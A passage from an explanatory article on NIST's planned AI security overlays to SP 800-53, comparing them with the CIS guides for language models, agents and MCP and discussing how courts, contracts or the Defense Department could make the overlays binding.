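NIST has not narrowed the project in this way. The renamed page lists the same five use cases, now with "SI" in their names, and the aim is still to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. NIST did not alter its earlier publications, so the concept paper and the outline keep their original titles, and finding all the project's documents requires searching under both names.

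### What organizations can use meanwhile

Other bodies have published guidance while NIST works on its drafts. In April 2026, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organization, released three guides with the companies Astrix Security and Cequence Security. They extend the CIS Controls, a list of recommended security practices much shorter than NIST's catalogue. Center for Internet Security's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* describes one guide for each of three layers:

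- **Language models:** risks from prompts, from the other text a model receives, and from the exposure of sensitive information.
- **Agents:** safe use of tools, limits on autonomy and appropriate access to company systems.
- **Model Context Protocol (MCP):** secure access to tools through this protocol, a common way to connect models to software and data, with logs that auditors can check.

Much like NIST, CIS wants organizations to secure AI without adopting a new framework, so it adapts controls they may already use. But CIS divides the subject by layer, while NIST divides it by use. The ferry company with a coding assistant would need all three CIS guides, because its assistant runs on a language model, acts as an agent and may reach the code through MCP. Under NIST's plan, the company could start with the agent volume.

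The guides barely overlap with what NIST has published so far. CIS covers language models and agents, for which NIST has no overlay text, and has no separate guide for predictive AI, the subject of NIST's outline. A company can therefore use the two together. But the guides do not help a federal agency meet its duty to use SP 800-53 unless someone matches their advice to NIST's controls. The two companies also have a commercial interest in subjects that are prominent in the guides. Astrix specializes in securing agents and their credentials, and Cequence in securing applications and the interfaces between them.

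### How the overlays could become binding

NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays, but other organizations could. A federal agency could adopt one as policy for its own systems, or a company could write one into a contract with its AI supplier, which would then have to comply.

Courts and regulators could also give the overlays weight. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that the Cyber AI Profile may become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people who sue a company after a breach. The overlays would be easier to apply in a dispute than the profile, because a lawyer could ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had scanned its model after a significant change, as the outline recommends under RA-05. An outline would carry less weight than a draft, and a draft less than a final version.

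The Defense Department may offer a more direct route to adoption by private companies. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets US defense policy, requires a security framework for AI. If the department based the framework on SP 800-53 and applied it to contractors, many private companies would have to implement AI controls that are now optional. The department could use NIST's overlays, since its existing AI guide draws on the same catalog of controls. It could also extend that guide, which covers AI systems from design to monitoring and, unlike the overlays, is already available.
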